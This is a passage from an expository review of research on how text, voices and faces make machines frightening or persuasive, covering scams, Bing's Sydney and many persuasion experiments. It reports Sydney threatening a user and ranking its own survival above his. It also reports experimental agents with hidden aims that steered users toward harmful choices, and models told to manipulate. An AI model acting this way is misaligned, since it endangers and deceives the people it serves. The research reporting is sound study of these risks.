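For this kind of fear, then, people do seem to need the impression of a mind, though a face is only one way to create it. Participants in these experiments reported feeling uneasy or unnerved, which is much milder than what people in Hawaii described. Unease also doesn't necessarily give a machine more influence, since a person who finds a chatbot creepy can stop using it.

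### Threats and who makes them

Unlike a warning, a threat is a statement that somebody intends to cause harm, so it needs a threatener, real or invented. But the threatener doesn't need a face, as a wave of extortion emails in 2018 and 2019 showed.

In these emails, a supposed hacker claimed to have infected the recipient's computer through a pornographic website and filmed the recipient through the camera. The hacker threatened to send the video to the recipient's contacts unless the recipient paid in Bitcoin. The claims were a bluff, sent to enormous numbers of people using the same few templates. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) examined 4.3 million of the emails. About half quoted a password supposedly belonging to the recipient. The researchers checked a sample of these passwords against 21 public data breaches and found about 51% of them.

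To estimate the revenue, the researchers collected the Bitcoin addresses in the emails and used public transaction records to find others that the same people probably controlled. They filtered out transfers that did not look like victims' payments, such as amounts far outside the range the emails demanded. This left about 2,300 payments totaling between $1.30 million and $1.35 million over 11 months, or a little under $580 each. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because the emails they studied were probably only a small part of a global campaign.

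The emails do have a persona, a hacker who writes as "I" and, depending on the version, claims to belong to an international hacking group, claims to develop spyware, or mentions his nationality to excuse his English. The threat depends on this persona because it supplies the intention to do harm. But the persona consists entirely of typed claims, which software can send to millions of people who never see or hear anyone.

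On the appraisal account, quoting a real password should have made the threat more frightening, because it suggests that the rest of the story is true and concerns this reader in particular. The study can't confirm this because the senders used the same Bitcoin addresses in emails with and without passwords, so nobody can tell which version earned more. The senders also didn't ask for more money when they quoted a password, which surprised Paquet-Clouston and colleagues. The proportion of recipients who paid is unknown.

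#### A relative's voice

Some threats work only if they seem to involve a particular person. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a million dollars for the girl's release. The daughter was safe on a ski trip. DeStefano described the call to a US Senate subcommittee that June, and the case became a standard example of voice cloning, in which software imitates a person's voice from recordings. As far as is publicly known, nobody has confirmed that software produced the voice.

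People find cloned voices hard to detect. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using short clips of cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble, and advised families to agree on a secret word.

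The US Federal Trade Commission received more than 36,000 reports in 2022 of swindlers posing as friends or family, The Washington Post reported in March 2023. Over 5,100 of these cases happened by phone, and victims lost more than $11 million in them. The figures don't show how many callers used cloned voices. Criminals made such calls before cloning became easy, relying on a bad line and a frightened relative.

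The voice convinced DeStefano that her daughter was in danger because it sounded like her daughter, and a pleasant synthetic voice that sounded like nobody in particular would not have done so. Scammers can also impersonate someone without a voice. In the "Hi Mum" scam, the criminal sends a text message claiming to be the victim's child, who has supposedly lost their phone and needs money. Australia's consumer regulator counted more than 1,150 victims in the first seven months of 2022, with losses of 2.6 million Australian dollars. The scam depends on a persona, because victims think they are helping a son or daughter, but a text message can be enough to establish it.

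#### Sydney

The clearest case of a chatbot's persona frightening people occurred in February 2023, when Microsoft gave some users early access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, its former internal code name. It told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published some of its hidden instructions, that he was a threat and that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

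Sydney did all of this through conversational text, without a face or a voice. But its persona mattered far more than the gloomy fundraiser's did. Declarations of love and hostility make sense only if they come from someone, and the same sentences in a list of search results would have looked like quotations or errors. Sydney also had a name, seemed to hold grudges and claimed to have feelings. Gray and Wegner's experiments suggest that a computer described as able to feel is especially likely to unnerve people.

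Roose wrote that the conversation unsettled him so deeply that he had trouble sleeping. His explanation was only partly about Sydney as a character. He worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do destructive things, a fear that a person could also have after reading a technical report. He had also steered the conversation toward dark material by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", a term from the psychologist Carl Jung. The published exchanges were the ones people found striking enough to share, so they can't show how often Sydney frightened anyone. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, which left the chatbot less time to drift into the character.

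## What makes text persuasive: information, exchange and tailoring

Sydney unsettled people partly because it seemed like a person. Changing people's opinions is different from unsettling them, and text can do it with no face, no voice and very little personality. Text might persuade readers by giving them information, responding to what they say, or tailoring the message to what the sender knows about them. An ordinary chatbot can do all three at once, so the most useful experiments vary one and hold the others constant.

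### Information

The best evidence about information comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared language models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people. In most conversations, a participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a language model, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

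Ordinary recruits from an online panel moved opinions 4.7 points further than the control chat did, and people who had done well in a persuasion tournament moved them 7.2 points further. The best human group in this experiment was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and earned more the better they did relative to the AI. They moved opinions 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

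The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to argue with the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

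In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers also tested the AI when it had to write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

This points to the volume of information, because the slowed AI presumably had the same knowledge as before and its conversations lasted as many turns, but it could say less in them. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders,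 the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like, but it persuaded them less. Its replies were also shorter and slower, so this doesn't show that seeming human weakens influence. But any benefit from seeming more human was too small to make up for the shorter replies.

The case for volume has some gaps. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered. A wait of a minute and a half gives people time to think of objections, and may also bore them. The claim counts don't fit perfectly either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better, so the debaters must have persuaded more with each claim or had some other advantage that the count doesn't measure.

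An earlier set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), varied information more directly. In these experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers randomly gave the models different instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some strategies that sound more personal did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which human campaigners use to draw people out about their own experiences.

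Hause Lin and colleagues found something similar in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This result and the randomised instructions make it unlikely that the link between claims and persuasion is a coincidence, although an instruction to use facts probably changes tone and structure too.

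#### True and false claims

In these studies, "information" means checkable statements, many of which were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the later contest, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

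It is unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, such as the effect of a policy on rents. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If so, the AI would be exploiting a shortcut in people's reasoning, which comes close to the working definition of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

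#### How far the contest result goes

In the last of the four experiments, the AI also outperformed people at raising small donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so its appeal was again largely informational.

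However, everyone had to type, so the canvassers couldn't use their faces or voices, which may be a large part of why they are good at the job. The contest shows how much a machine can do through text alone, but not how much a face would add for a person or a machine. All the persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend or family doctor sending the same messages might do much better than a champion debater.

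An AI that persuades by writing a lot depends on people reading what it writes. Participants had also signed up for a study and were paid for their attention. They stayed in the conversation for a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most people would give to a political message that turned up on their phone.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The small effect that remained is still evidence that some people had really changed their minds, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer months later.

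### Exchange

A chatbot seems more like a person than a leaflet does because it replies. Researchers can test whether the exchange matters by comparing a chat with text that nobody can reply to.

In two of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting with the model that wrote it. Chatting moved opinions further than reading did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. This suggests that exchange is valuable, but the static message still achieved roughly two thirds of the chat's effect without responding to anything the reader thought.

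Even the remaining third may not be due to exchange. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, over seven turns, so people who chatted probably read several times as many words as those who read the article. If more information makes text more persuasive, a longer article might have narrowed the gap.

#### The same content in two formats

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the content the same while comparing articles with a chatbot. Prebunking means rebutting a false claim before people meet it. Shortly before the American election of November 2024, 5,432 registered voters either read articles written by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot that worked from the same articles. The chatbot was scripted to introduce each rumour, give the rebuttal, ask for a reaction and answer questions. Control groups read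 or chatted about other election topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real published articles that spread the rumours, including one about dead people on the voter rolls.

Prebunking reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the articles, but the two worked about equally well at reducing belief in rumours. The estimated effects on trust in the election were larger for the chatbot.

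The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either the chatbot or the articles, as Linegar and colleagues warn. The researchers wanted precise results for the chatbot, so they planned to give articles to only 10% of participants, and 624 people ended up in that group. A rough calculation from the precision they report for the overall effect suggests that the two formats would have had to differ by about a third of a point to give a significant result, which is as large as the whole effect of prebunking. The study does make it unlikely that the chatbot was vastly better.

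About 31% of the chatbot group also sent fewer than three messages, so many people had little or no conversation. A format that relies on users to reply can fail when they don't, which isn't a risk with an article, although people can skim an article.

#### Leaflets against a vaccine chatbot

A trial with parents made a more even comparison. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not received the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers, or who weren't sure whether their children had. One group received no message. Another read official health materials of about 600 to 700 words. The other two talked to GPT-4o, which used its usual paragraphs and bullet points with one group and a chattier style of no more than three sentences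 per message with the other. Reading and chatting both had to last at least three minutes.

Immediately afterwards, the official materials raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message. The usual chatbot raised it by 0.48 and the chattier one by 0.33. The difference between the materials and the usual chatbot is too small to mean much. After 45 days, only the materials still had a detectable effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. No group reported more vaccinations than the group that received no message.

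The researchers had tried the chatty style because earlier work linked informal cues to greater social presence, the sense of being with someone. It produced the smallest immediate gain, but it also used far fewer words, about 373 per conversation compared with 821 for the usual chatbot, so the small gain may again reflect less information. After 15 days, though, the chatty version still had a detectable effect, unlike the usual chatbot. The number of words doesn't explain that reversal, which may be chance because fewer parents answered the later surveys.

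Parents found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the official materials, but this didn't make it more persuasive. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the trial is good evidence that a well-written page with no speaker can match a conversation when people spend similar amounts of time on both.

That condition matters outside a laboratory. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal wondered whether every hesitant parent would choose to spend three minutes on a government web page. In the trial, parents spent 69 seconds longer with the usual chatbot than with the materials. In a separate American trial, a chatbot beat an official brochure, but parents spent much more time with it. So exchange may help partly by keeping some people reading, even if a minute of chat is no more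 persuasive than a minute with a good leaflet.

#### Why the cards won on health

Akbulut and colleagues compared chat with cards in finance, health and public policy, and chat did best in finance. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Those who talked to the model were more likely than those who read cards to shift toward the fund it favoured, and more likely to stake a bonus that seemed real on their choice. The researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people work through the technical details.

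On health, one version of the chatbot strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject than on the others, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the material in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually effective. They presented reviews from members of a focus group, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards supposedly summarised search results.

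If the reviews made the difference, human voices did help, but they belonged to invented customers quoted on a card, and the machine needed no persona to present them. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the possibility means that the health result isn't clear evidence that impersonal text persuades better than conversation. The result was also specific to one measure. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, it was better than the cards at getting people to switch from one supplement to the other.

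The comparisons suggest that exchange often helps but isn't necessary. Its advantage is clearest where the chat also contained more material than the text, or where people had something complicated to work out.

### Tailoring

The third possibility is that text persuades because someone has tailored it to the reader. Tailoring requires data about the reader but no visible speaker. The best-known form is psychological targeting, which matches messages to personality. It became notorious in 2018, when journalists reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns.

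The classic evidence is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, which Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had "liked". They used an existing database of users who had taken a personality test to find which pages were popular with extraverts and which with introverts, so that they could aim adverts at the fans of those pages.

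One of their campaigns sold beauty products to women in the UK. The advert for extraverts said "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the one for introverts said "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw the advert that matched their supposed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other one. The campaign reached more than three million people but led to only 390 sales.

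Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that this was not a proper experiment, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to adverts. Facebook's software chooses whom to show an advert to, partly by predicting who will respond. It could have shown the quiet advert to one set of introverts and the loud advert to a different set. If the first set contained keener shoppers, the quiet advert would have sold more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The criticism is still serious, because the researchers had no control over the selection and only limited information about it.

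#### Conflicting results with language models

Language models make tailoring much less work, because nobody has to write each version by hand. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write adverts and political appeals for people with particular traits, values or political views. In studies with 1,788 participants, people generally found messages more persuasive when the messages suited their profile.

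Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported another large effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people hold short written debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, GPT-4 did about as well as a person. These two results don't by themselves show that the personal facts made the difference, because one comparison can be statistically significant and another not even when the gap between them is mostly noise.

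The larger experiments found that personalisation had much less effect. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations in several ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it. In others, they trained models on data that also included age, gender, party and ideology. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point, while telling a model to concentrate on facts added 2.3. Lin and colleagues also found that personalisation made little difference to how well chatbots persuaded voters.

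#### Different things called tailoring

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these studies may disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. For example, the choice of comparison group affects the size of the reported gain. Suppose a general advert persuades 10 people in 100, a matching one persuades 11 and a mismatched one persuades 8. Comparing the matching advert with the mismatched one gives a gain of 3 points, but comparing it with the general advert gives a gain of 1. In the beauty campaign, the researchers compared matching adverts with mismatched ones, while the large political experiments compared personalised conversations with ordinary ones.

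The ordinary conversations were also tailored in a sense. If someone tells a chatbot that she opposes a new railway because of the cost, it can address cost even if it has no prior data about her. Data collected in advance will add less when she is supplying better data as she types. This would explain why tailoring might matter more for an advert, where the advertiser has to guess what concerns the reader.

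Tailoring can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested single messages, without conversation. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to people's demographic and political details worked no better on average than the others. Demographic details may be a poor guide to which argument will persuade someone. Personality might be a better guide, at least in lipstick advertising.

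Studies also differ in what they measure. Asking people how persuasive they find a message is easier than changing their minds, and people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded. For example, an extravert may enjoy a phone advert full of parties and still not want the phone. Positive results based on such ratings are therefore weaker evidence of influence than even a small change in opinion measured before and after the message.

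The vaccine trial also suggests that tailoring is not a major cause of persuasion. Sehgal and colleagues gave the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and it still did no better than official materials written for everyone in the country. If tailoring were a major cause, such a sensible and relevant form of it would probably have helped.

The average effect of personal data on a political opinion therefore seems to be small. A small effect can still do harm, since a campaign that reaches millions of people may care about half a point. The experiments also used fairly bland information, whereas the extortion emails were tailored with a victim's real password. Researchers can't ethically test messages that draw on someone's debts, illness or recent bereavement.

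### Hidden aims

In most of these experiments the persuader argued openly for a position. A chatbot can also pose as a neutral adviser while working toward a goal of its own. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people each talk with one of three text agents about decisions such as what to buy or how to handle an emotional conflict. One agent tried to help the user. Another secretly aimed to steer the user toward a harmful option. The third had the same kind of hidden aim and was also given explicit psychological tactics.

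In the purchasing decisions, 62% of people who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim shifted toward a harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to the helpful agent. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the psychological tactics made no further difference, with 60% shifting in the purchasing decisions and 42% in the emotional ones.

The decisions were imaginary, so people had less reason to be careful than they would with their own money. The study also had no group that read static text, so it can't show whether the conversation was necessary. But the agents steered people without a face or a voice. The agents did rely on a role. People presumably took the agent for an assistant on their side, and a hidden aim works only while they believe that. In this respect the agents are more like the "Hi Mum" scammers than a news feed.

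Manipulative tactics also added little in the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group or encouraged them to doubt what others told them.

These associations are weak evidence about what each tactic does. The model may have used guilt when it was already losing the argument, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident. The comparison between instructions to manipulate and instructions that gave only a goal is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned those instructions at random. It suggests that the number of manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies poorly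 predicts how much it will persuade people. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, an agent with a hidden aim and no prescribed tactics did as much damage as one that was given tactics.

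## What warmth, a name, a voice or a face adds

A face or a voice might have helped the agents with hidden aims steer even more people. Users often say they want machines to be more human-like. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted briefly with a text chatbot, and 76% said they would prefer a more human-like one.

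People who like a machine don't necessarily believe or obey it, and a human-like cue can put people off. Few experiments both vary one cue at a time and measure liking, trust, belief and compliance separately.

### How a human-like cue could help or hurt

The usual explanation for why human-like cues might help a machine influence people is social presence, the feeling that another being is there. Someone who feels this may want the machine's approval or feel rude refusing its requests. If this explanation is right, people should like, trust and obey a machine more as it becomes more human-like, and a voice and a face should work better than text.

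The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective or accurate than people. It predicts that human-like traits make people rely on a machine less for some tasks, so making a calculator chatty would give people less reason to rely on it. In an experiment that S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim published in 2019, people booking a flight were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, especially if they already believed that machines handle such information more securely.

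The heuristic also has a negative form, the belief that machines are too rigid for subjective judgements and can't recognise feelings. In this case human-like cues should make a machine more persuasive, because they make it seem less like a machine. Someone who wants advice on comforting a grieving friend might listen more to a chatbot that sounds as if it understands grief. Because the two forms together can explain almost any result after the fact, they are useful as an explanation only if researchers measure which belief people hold or predict in advance which one a task will bring to mind.

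People can also notice when someone is trying to persuade them, which consumer researchers call persuasion knowledge. If a salesman praises a shopper's taste, she may discount what he then says about the coat. Compliments and personal remarks from a machine should therefore backfire when they look like sales tactics, particularly if the machine is asking for money. The suspicion that Lee's flattering computer aroused fits this prediction.

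Finally, a human-like machine can make people uncomfortable, either by causing the unease that Gray and Wegner measured or by seeming intrusive. Rowe, in *The AI doc will see you, if that's OK with you*, describes research in which patients were more likely to find a health chatbot intrusive if it already knew their medical history and chatted with them on familiar terms. If discomfort is why people ignore a human-like machine, they should also dislike it. If they like it more and still follow it less, discomfort is probably not the reason.

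### Warmth

Warmth is easy to add to text, since a designer only has to change a chatbot's instructions. An experiment at Penn State University suggests that warmth can make people too trusting. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use an assistant that gave them false health information. One of the false claims, according to Digital Trends, was that ginger could outperform chemotherapy as a cancer treatment. Some participants got a conversational version, which made small talk, remembered details and displayed its replies gradually, as if typing. Others got a flat version with instant, impersonal replies.

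People trusted the conversational version more and were less inclined to see it as mechanical and incapable of judgement. The researchers concluded that a conversational style builds trust by suppressing this view, the negative machine heuristic. The effect on trust is fairly secure because the researchers assigned the two styles at random. Their explanation is less certain because they couldn't assign beliefs about machines. People who came to trust the assistant for some other reason might also have stopped thinking of it as rigid.

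However, some participants could check the assistant's claims against evidence, and those who did found the information less credible. Digital Trends reported that just seeing a button for checking claims made almost no difference, and that half of the people who could choose whether to use it never did.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that warmth could make an assistant less persuasive. Its 407 participants, all in the UK, considered a fictional city threatened by floods, where experts recommended reserving money for the risks of a new barrier system, leaving less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

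All four versions of the assistant used the same arguments. A warm version greeted participants, praised their questions and added emojis. Another tailored its explanations to each participant's job, studies or hobbies, and said that it was doing so. A third did both, and a plain version did neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone weakened the effect by about 7 points. The version with both was about 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

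Persuasion knowledge could explain why each feature backfired, since praise for a routine question can sound like a sales technique. But the version with both features should then have done worst, and instead most of the drop disappeared when they were combined. Yazan and colleagues suggest that remarks about someone's hobbies suit a warm assistant and sound odd from a neutral one. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and haven't tested it.

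Length may also have played a part. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were analogies that added no information about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor tailoring alone had a significant effect, but the interaction between them still did. The separate effects were also smaller than an experiment of this size could reliably detect, so the 7 points are probably an overestimate.

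The assistant's style made no detectable difference to what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, but the assistant's arguments probably had some effect, because many more people turned against the experts than toward them.

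#### Why the two results differ

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Liao and Sundar reported trust in the assistant, while warmth in the flood experiment reduced belief in the assistant's arguments. People can trust an adviser more without finding a particular argument more convincing. However, Yazan and colleagues also measured trust and found that warmth had no detectable effect on it.

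The two results most likely differ because the teams compared warmth with different things. Participants in the flood experiment rated even the neutral versions above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.49 out of 7, probably because language models are friendly by default. The Penn State researchers deliberately built a stiff assistant for comparison. Going from stiff to friendly may increase trust even if going from friendly to effusive does not. If so, warmth is less of a worry than the Penn State result suggests, because few commercial chatbots are as stiff as that assistant.

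The topics differed too. People may want a human touch when they are worried about an illness and a machine's supposed objectivity when they are judging a flood budget, as the two forms of the machine heuristic would predict. Testing this would require an experiment that tried both styles on both topics.

Other human-like habits of speech can also reduce influence. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed less with a search assistant that expressed uncertainty in the first person. An assistant that writes "I'm not sure" sounds more like a person, but it also gives people a good reason to doubt the answer. Yazan and colleagues cite another experiment in which participants relied less on language models that imitated the speech of the participants' own social group.

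### A name and a character

Reani and colleagues found that calling an investment chatbot David had no measurable effect on how human it seemed. But designers usually add a name as part of a character, and the whole character might matter more than the name alone.

In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), 76 people talked to a chatbot representing a charity. Some versions had human features such as a name and a narrative, and each version used either emotional or logical appeals. Participants saw the versions with these features as more human, but they had a more negative attitude toward them and were no more willing to donate. They preferred the chatbot that had no human features and used logical appeals.

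The negative attitude fits both discomfort and persuasion knowledge, since a charity plainly uses its chatbot to seek donations. The experiment was so small that the lack of a gain in donations shows very little. If half the participants got each version and the character really increased willingness to donate by 0.29 standard deviations, the average effect of a fear appeal, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

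#### A test in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. After their survey in ten countries, they ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted in their own language with a GPT-4o chatbot, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew it was a machine.

The researchers varied two sets of cues, one for the chatbot's presentation and one for its sociability. The human-like version had a local equivalent of the name Alex and an emoji of a person, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. The sociable chatbot expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's manner, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

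Users rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale when both bundles were in their human-like form, and about 0.2 points more when only one was. When the researchers analysed each country separately, the full combination had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, so they overstate their results when they describe the increase as reliable across all the countries. The combination may also have had an effect in the other three, but each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users per country, which may be too few to detect it.

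The researchers measured trust with a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted almost exactly the same number to the most and least human-like versions. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (conventionally a small effect) or more, so this null result is informative, unlike the one on donations.

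The human-like versions made people write more, by about 0.25 standard deviations. The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had told it to, so longer messages from each side may have prompted longer replies from the other.

These results are hard to reconcile with social presence theory. If a stronger sense that someone is there produced trust, people should have entrusted more points to a chatbot they found more human. The researchers' explanation is that the human-like cues didn't change how capable people thought the chatbot was. Participants didn't rate the human-like versions as significantly more intelligent or competent, and someone deciding whether to rely on a machine may care more about its competence than its friendliness.

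The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants who used the human-like versions were more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with human-like presentation but little sociability, and less interest in using it again. This may be because an agent with a person's name and a cold manner seems false, similar to the clash between tailoring and a neutral tone in the flood experiment. But the researchers made many comparisons between small groups, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one country.

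Their survey also suggests why a name might have so little effect. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 22% how fast it replied. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it. A competent text chatbot already has the features people mentioned most, even without a name or persona.

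### A voice and a face

Besides giving the impression of a person, a voice adds emphasis and emotion, and it makes people take in the words at the speaker's pace instead of their own. A video of a speaker also adds expressions and gestures. If people respond more strongly to a talking avatar than to text, any of these differences might be the cause.

The largest comparison of video with text used political messages from humans. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested 72 clips in two experiments with 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript, or do neither.

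People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the event it showed had really happened than people who read a transcript. Video had a much smaller advantage in changing attitudes. The gap between video and transcript was about the same size as the gap between transcript and no message, or smaller. So people could be persuaded without seeing or hearing anyone, but seeing and hearing the speaker added to the effect. A face and a voice may matter most when the aim is to convince people that something happened, as with a fabricated recording of a politician taking a bribe.

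#### Talking to an older self

*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and an avatar. Its 92 participants answered questions about their lives and hopes, and a language model wrote memories for a version of each person 30 years older. Participants then talked to this future self for about seven to ten minutes. One group typed, another heard a clone of their own voice, and a third saw a moving, talking avatar with their own face, aged by software. A control group talked to a neutral chatbot with a generic voice.

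The text, voice and avatar versions of the future self all made people feel more connected to the person they would become than the control did. The adjusted gains were 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the avatar, and did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that people could get similar benefits from whichever format was available.

The evidence for this is weak because each group had only 23 people. A comparison of two groups that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The text version also showed the aged portrait, so it had a static face. The control did worse despite having a voice and a static face, which suggests that the personal story or the portrait mattered more than just having a voice and a face.

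Albrecht and colleagues also argue that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. People who rated the future self as more persuasive gained more, with a correlation of 0.39. But the researchers didn't assign people to compelling or dull conversations, so someone who already found it easy to imagine growing old might have enjoyed the conversation more and gained more from it.

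The format seemed to affect what people talked about. Career matters made up 53% of the text conversations, while people using voice or the avatar spent more time on questions such as the meaning of life. Even if two formats are equally effective on average, they may influence people about different things.

#### A whale and a celebrity

The best evidence that a voice and a face strengthen an AI's influence comes from an experiment on sustainable shopping. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke aloud with an animated avatar that resembled a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed ordinary woman. A fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

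Before and after, everyone chose one product from each of four pairs on a screen. The products in each pair had the same price, but one had less packaging, so people could make between zero and four sustainable choices.

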